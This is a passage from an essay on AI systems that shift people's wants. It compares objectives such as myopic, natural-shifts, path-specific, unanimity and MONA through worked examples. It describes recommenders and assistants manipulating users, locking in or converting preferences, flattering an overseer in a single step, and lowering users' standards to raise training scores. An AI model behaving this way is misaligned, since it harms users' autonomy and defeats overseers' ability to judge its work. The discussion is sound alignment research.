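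But looking further ahead can also lead a system to avoid influencing people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a news service that can offer a reader ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better rating at first, but it makes the reader disillusioned with the whole service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader rates clickbait at 6 and news at 5. After one piece of clickbait she rates news at 1 and clickbait at 0, and her trust never returns. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait first, then switches to news because it now rates higher, and collects 15 points over ten steps. Ten steps of news would have earned 50. Looking two steps ahead is enough to prevent this, because clickbait followed by news earns 6 + 1 = 7, while news followed by clickbait earns 5 + 6 = 11.

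According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans far enough ahead to account for the drawbacks of clickbait may also be able to benefit from getting people addicted.

The myopic objective fails in other ways. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one, because that is what he wants now. And because Derek approves of the first step toward becoming a poet, it pushes him into a life he will hate.

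It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video service chooses one video at a time, but picks the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. The length of the session depends on what the service recommends next, so each prediction already takes later recommendations into account. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, it eventually behaves like one that plans for the long term, provided its predictions are accurate enough and its surroundings don't change. The engineers might believe they had prevented the system from learning long-term influence when they had only slowed that learning.

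A newer method is meant to produce foresight without long-range optimization. *MONA* (2025) trains a system on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An overseer who understood clickbait could mark it down by 3 points, and the system would then choose news. The system has no incentive to learn a long, obscure plan that the overseer doesn't appreciate, because it isn't trained on the reward the plan would eventually bring.

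*MONA* looks like a real improvement on plain myopia, but the overseer now has to decide which future Alice to consult when judging a step. If Alice herself is the overseer, the system may still win her approval by flattering her in a single step. *MONA* aims to replace multi-step cheating with single-step cheating, which should be easier to catch.

### Scoring by the wants people would have had anyway

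A designer who worries about lock-in could score each step by the wants the person would have had by then without the AI. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural-shifts objective:

U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no AI) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here θ is a possible state of the person's mind, and R_θ is the reward function that goes with it. P is the probability that she would have been in that state at step t if the AI had done nothing.

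This objective helps Charlie, whose therapy chatbot encouraged his unhealthy thinking because he approved of it at the start. If he would have come to question that thinking on his own, the objective scores the later steps by what he would then have wanted. It also protects Bob, who would never have become a conspiracy theorist without the system.

This objective only partly solves Alice's problem. Suppose again that she has a 30 per cent chance of giving up on healthy food halfway through ten periods. Each possible Alice gives 10 to a period of the food she wants and 0 to a period of the other kind. In the second half, the objective therefore gives healthy food 0.7 × 10 = 7 and burgers 3. If the assistant leaves her mind alone, it expects 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8 per period, because she may start buying burgers. If it prevents her from changing, it gets 7. Prevention is therefore worth up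 to 6 points over the last five periods. That is less than the 15 it was worth when only her initial wants counted, but the assistant still gains by making sure she keeps wanting healthy food, which is her more likely preference.

The objective fails more completely in Derek's case. Left alone, he would never write and would never lose his ambition to be a poet, so the objective scores every step by that ambition. Under this objective, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. The objective also fails for the news reader. Without clickbait she would have gone on trusting the service, so the objective rates every piece of clickbait at 6, however disillusioned she has become. It therefore rewards repeated clickbait, whereas even the myopic system stopped after the first piece. With the numbers above, ten steps of clickbait score 60, although the reader herself would give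 them a total of 6.

### Leaving one causal path out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop a more thorough version of the same idea. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. A person's political beliefs are an example. They remove from the score any benefit the system gets through its effect on those beliefs, without trying to specify which beliefs are desirable.

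The simplest example is a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot would have to push them into the river. An ordinary optimizer would do so. Under the path-specific objective, the robot evaluates each plan as if the person would stay where they are regardless of what it does. Pushing them then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot notices and takes the short path. It never uses the person's position as a means to its goal, but it also doesn't try to keep them in place or pull them out of the river.

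In Alice's case, the method calculates both her later wants and how she acts on them as if the assistant had not influenced her mind. The assistant then gains nothing by preventing her from changing her mind, so the remaining 6 points disappear.

However, an objective that ignores an effect's benefits also ignores its harms. If a reader's trust counts as delicate, the system evaluates tomorrow's clickbait as if she still trusted it. Designers can avoid this by treating her tastes as delicate but not her loyalty to the service, as Farquhar and colleagues do in a simulation of recommendations. The system may then serve her well to keep her loyalty. But designers have to draw this line separately for each kind of system, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. No choice of line helps Derek if his ambition is the desire he would have kept without the AI.

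A system can still influence people when its objective doesn't reward doing so. In the simulation, users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift but didn't stop it, and lost little accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only where accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare such cases to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but not from fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be like this, since people already meet influences from many directions. I find this less plausible for someone who gets most of their news from a single assistant.

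### Forbidding the effect itself

Designers who also worry about accidental influence can forbid it. The constrained objective adds up how the person rates each step at the time, but allows only policies under which her wants develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This rules out lock-in as well as conversion.

The constrained objective also rules out most of what a teacher or therapist does. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could persuade Taylor to take up either career, and Taylor would then prefer that career. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. Under the constrained objective, the system would still leave Taylor undecided, because persuasion would change what Taylor wants.

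Another option is to pick a single set of wants and score everything by it, which Carroll and colleagues call the privileged-reward objective. The chosen wants might be the ones a person would have if better informed, like the ideal desires that Brandt and Bykvist discussed. The difficulty is choosing them. Privileging the wants a person had before the AI influenced them gives the right answer for Bob but the wrong one in the clickbait case, where a trusting reader asks for clickbait and then, once disillusioned, asks for news. The disillusioned reader is the better judge, despite having been harmed by the system. And if Derek's ambition is the privileged want, serving it still turns him into someone who hates his life.

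The last proposal gives each of the person's possible selves a veto instead of choosing among them. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as inaction when judged by every set of wants the person could come to have. Among such policies, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Pettigrew has proposed a similar test for nudges, that people should consider a nudge beneficial both before and after it happens.

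This unanimity rule has a large advantage over any sum or average because it doesn't require comparing the strength of different selves' wants. Each self only compares the policy with inaction, on its own scale. The rule also lets the AI help Taylor, though it doesn't determine which career to recommend.

But the rule makes it easy for an action to be vetoed. When Diana is tired, she doesn't want her trainer to nudge her, so the trainer must do nothing, even if she would soon be glad of the exercise. The rule also counts desires that the system could produce but never will. Suppose an assistant could teach Alice to cook, and could also, by acting differently, turn her into someone who hates cooking. That hypothetical Alice can veto the lessons. A more capable system can change people in more ways, so there are more possible selves who could object, and the system may be allowed to do less.

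### What the eight objectives recommend

Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy under each objective for five examples. The table gives their results when people start with their original wants and the system plans far enough ahead for conversion to be worthwhile. The water drinker always drinks one unit less than he aims to, and an assistant can make him anxious enough to aim higher.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana | Water drinker |
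|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial wants | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone | Make anxious |
| Wants at each step | Convert | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Final wants | Convert | Push until the last step | News | Nudge | Leave alone |
| One step ahead | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone | Indifferent |
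| Wants without the AI | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone | Make anxious |
| No change from the course without AI | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| One privileged set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Make anxious |
| Unanimity | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone | Make anxious |

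Only the constrained objective avoids clear harm in every column, and it does so because the system never acts. Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as inaction. A company could get the same results by not building the system. The unanimity rule is nearly as strict, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that if it permits only inaction in some setting, designers should ask whether the system ought to exist there.

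The water drinker example shows that a person can suffer even when all his possible selves agree. Once the assistant has frightened him into drinking the two units he wanted, every possible version of him thinks that two is better than one. The frightened man is anxious, but he counts the anxiety against both amounts of water, so it doesn't affect his comparison. He still ends up rating his situation far lower than he did before. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess. It looks to me like a fairly clear failure, because the man asked for more water and the assistant also gave him a phobia.

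The researchers chose several of these small examples to expose particular flaws. The examples show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that unanimity is too cautious to be useful, because AI systems will influence people whatever their designers do. They would permit influence up to a limit, measured as the distance between what a person is expected to want with the system and what they would be expected to want under some baseline. They cap both the distance at each step and the total over time. A music service could then broaden someone's tastes a little each month, but not change them completely in a weekend.

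The cap is more practical than a ban, and it applies to lock-in too, since holding someone back also moves her away from the baseline. But it compares averages, so if a system had an even chance of pushing a person to either of two opposite extremes, the average might not move and the system would pass. The cap also treats good and bad changes of the same size alike. Kanwal and Tran add other limits, such as a rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out some of the bad changes. They leave open the size of the cap and the choice of baseline.

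### What would have happened without the AI

Most of these proposals depend on knowing how a person's wants would have developed if the AI had done nothing. For a new gadget that few people own, we could estimate this by watching people who don't have it. For a system that already shapes what people see, it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean. Researchers who study whether social media amplifies certain posts face the same problem. Carroll and colleagues report that some compare a platform's feed with one that shows the newest posts first, others with random recommendations, and others with no platform at all. A feed's influence could be strong by one of these standards and weak by another.

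Once AI is in general use, taking it away from one person doesn't show what her life would be like in a world without AI. In the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, assistants at their default settings double how far people lag behind changing conditions. Suppose a person's neighbours, who also have assistants, influence her as strongly as experience does. If we switch off only her assistant, the model's equations imply that she still lags 1.5 times as far as she would in a world without assistants, because her neighbours hold her back. Her own assistant therefore accounts for a quarter of her original lag, and all the assistants together account for half. A path-specific objective for her assistant could use either baseline, and the choice would change which values it treats as natural.

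Designers could avoid the question by taking the baseline from records of how people's wants developed before AI became common. But those records would soon be out of date. A system that treated them as showing how wants naturally develop would hold people to the tastes of an earlier generation, which is another form of lock-in.

Inaction can also be too low a baseline. If an assistant has done all of Alice's shopping for years, doing nothing means no food arrives. All her possible future selves would prefer almost any diet to none, so the unanimity rule would permit nearly anything. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a tutoring system with a human tutor instead. They also warn that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's current course involves something like addiction. These suggestions are sensible, but a designer who picks the human tutor has already decided what sort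 of influence is proper, a decision the baseline was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Doing without a formula

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for the right objective. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped build the model of changing wants, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and treat what they say and do as evidence. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. If Alice asked for a burger, such an assistant would ask whether she had lapsed or changed her mind, rather than assume either.

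This is good advice when there is something to find out. But Carroll and colleagues point out that such work usually assumes a single true reward function for the machine to learn. In their own examples, the machine already knows every set of wants a person could have, and the conflicts remain. Treating such a conflict as uncertainty may even make things worse. Suppose the machine gives equal credence to Bob's natural wants and his converted ones. Showing him a conspiracy theory then has an expected score of 0, and doing nothing has an expected score of −45, so the machine should show him the theory. It would have to be about 65 per cent sure that the natural Bob was the right judge before it left him alone. Minimising the worst possible regret also favours showing him the theory, because that is at most 110 points worse than doing nothing, judged by his natural wants, while doing nothing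 could be 200 points worse, judged by his converted wants.

Asking people repeatedly also means having to interpret answers that change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examined how people's moral judgements shifted from one session to the next. Two groups of participants relied on fewer features of the cases in later sessions. An AI system should go by their earlier answers if they had begun to skip some of the information, but by their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. More answers of the same kind wouldn't show which had happened, and the paper concludes that designers need to understand why preferences change.

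In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of its role rather than satisfy an individual's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, these are the standards of a good assistant. They argue that companies already do something like this, because the people who rate a chatbot's answers in training usually judge whether an answer meets certain criteria, not whether they personally want it.

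Roles can explain why Bob and Diana should be treated differently even though their scores are the same. A trainer's job includes nudging a tired client, but a news service has no such reason to turn its readers into conspiracy theorists. Roles also reduce the incentive to influence people. If someone other than Alice judges the assistant's work, the assistant can't raise its score just by changing what Alice wants, though it may still try to impress the judge.

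The standards are much less definite for a general assistant, which may act as Alice's dietitian in the morning and her waiter at night. A dietitian should probably remind her of her earlier request, and a waiter should bring the burger. Standards also change over time: people once expected a good doctor to hide a fatal diagnosis, and now they mostly expect the doctor to disclose it. Designers who write today's standards into a system will have to decide when to update them. If most people come to learn from AI what good advice looks like, AI systems will have helped shape the standards by which people judge them.

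Carroll and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from their results. People have no theory of how best to help someone whose wants are changing, yet they often help one another in ways everyone finds acceptable. AI systems might be able to do the same. For example, Ruth's friend can ring her on the morning of her birthday, hear how frightened she is and offer to move the booking, without knowing whether past desires count.

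The comparison is encouraging, but a friend has limits that an AI system may lack. He is persuading only Ruth, he can't try thousands of approaches to see which works, and she has known him long enough to tell when he is pushing. Companies that want their systems to give merely acceptable help still have to reward something in training. If they reward whatever users call acceptable, a system can score well by lowering users' standards.
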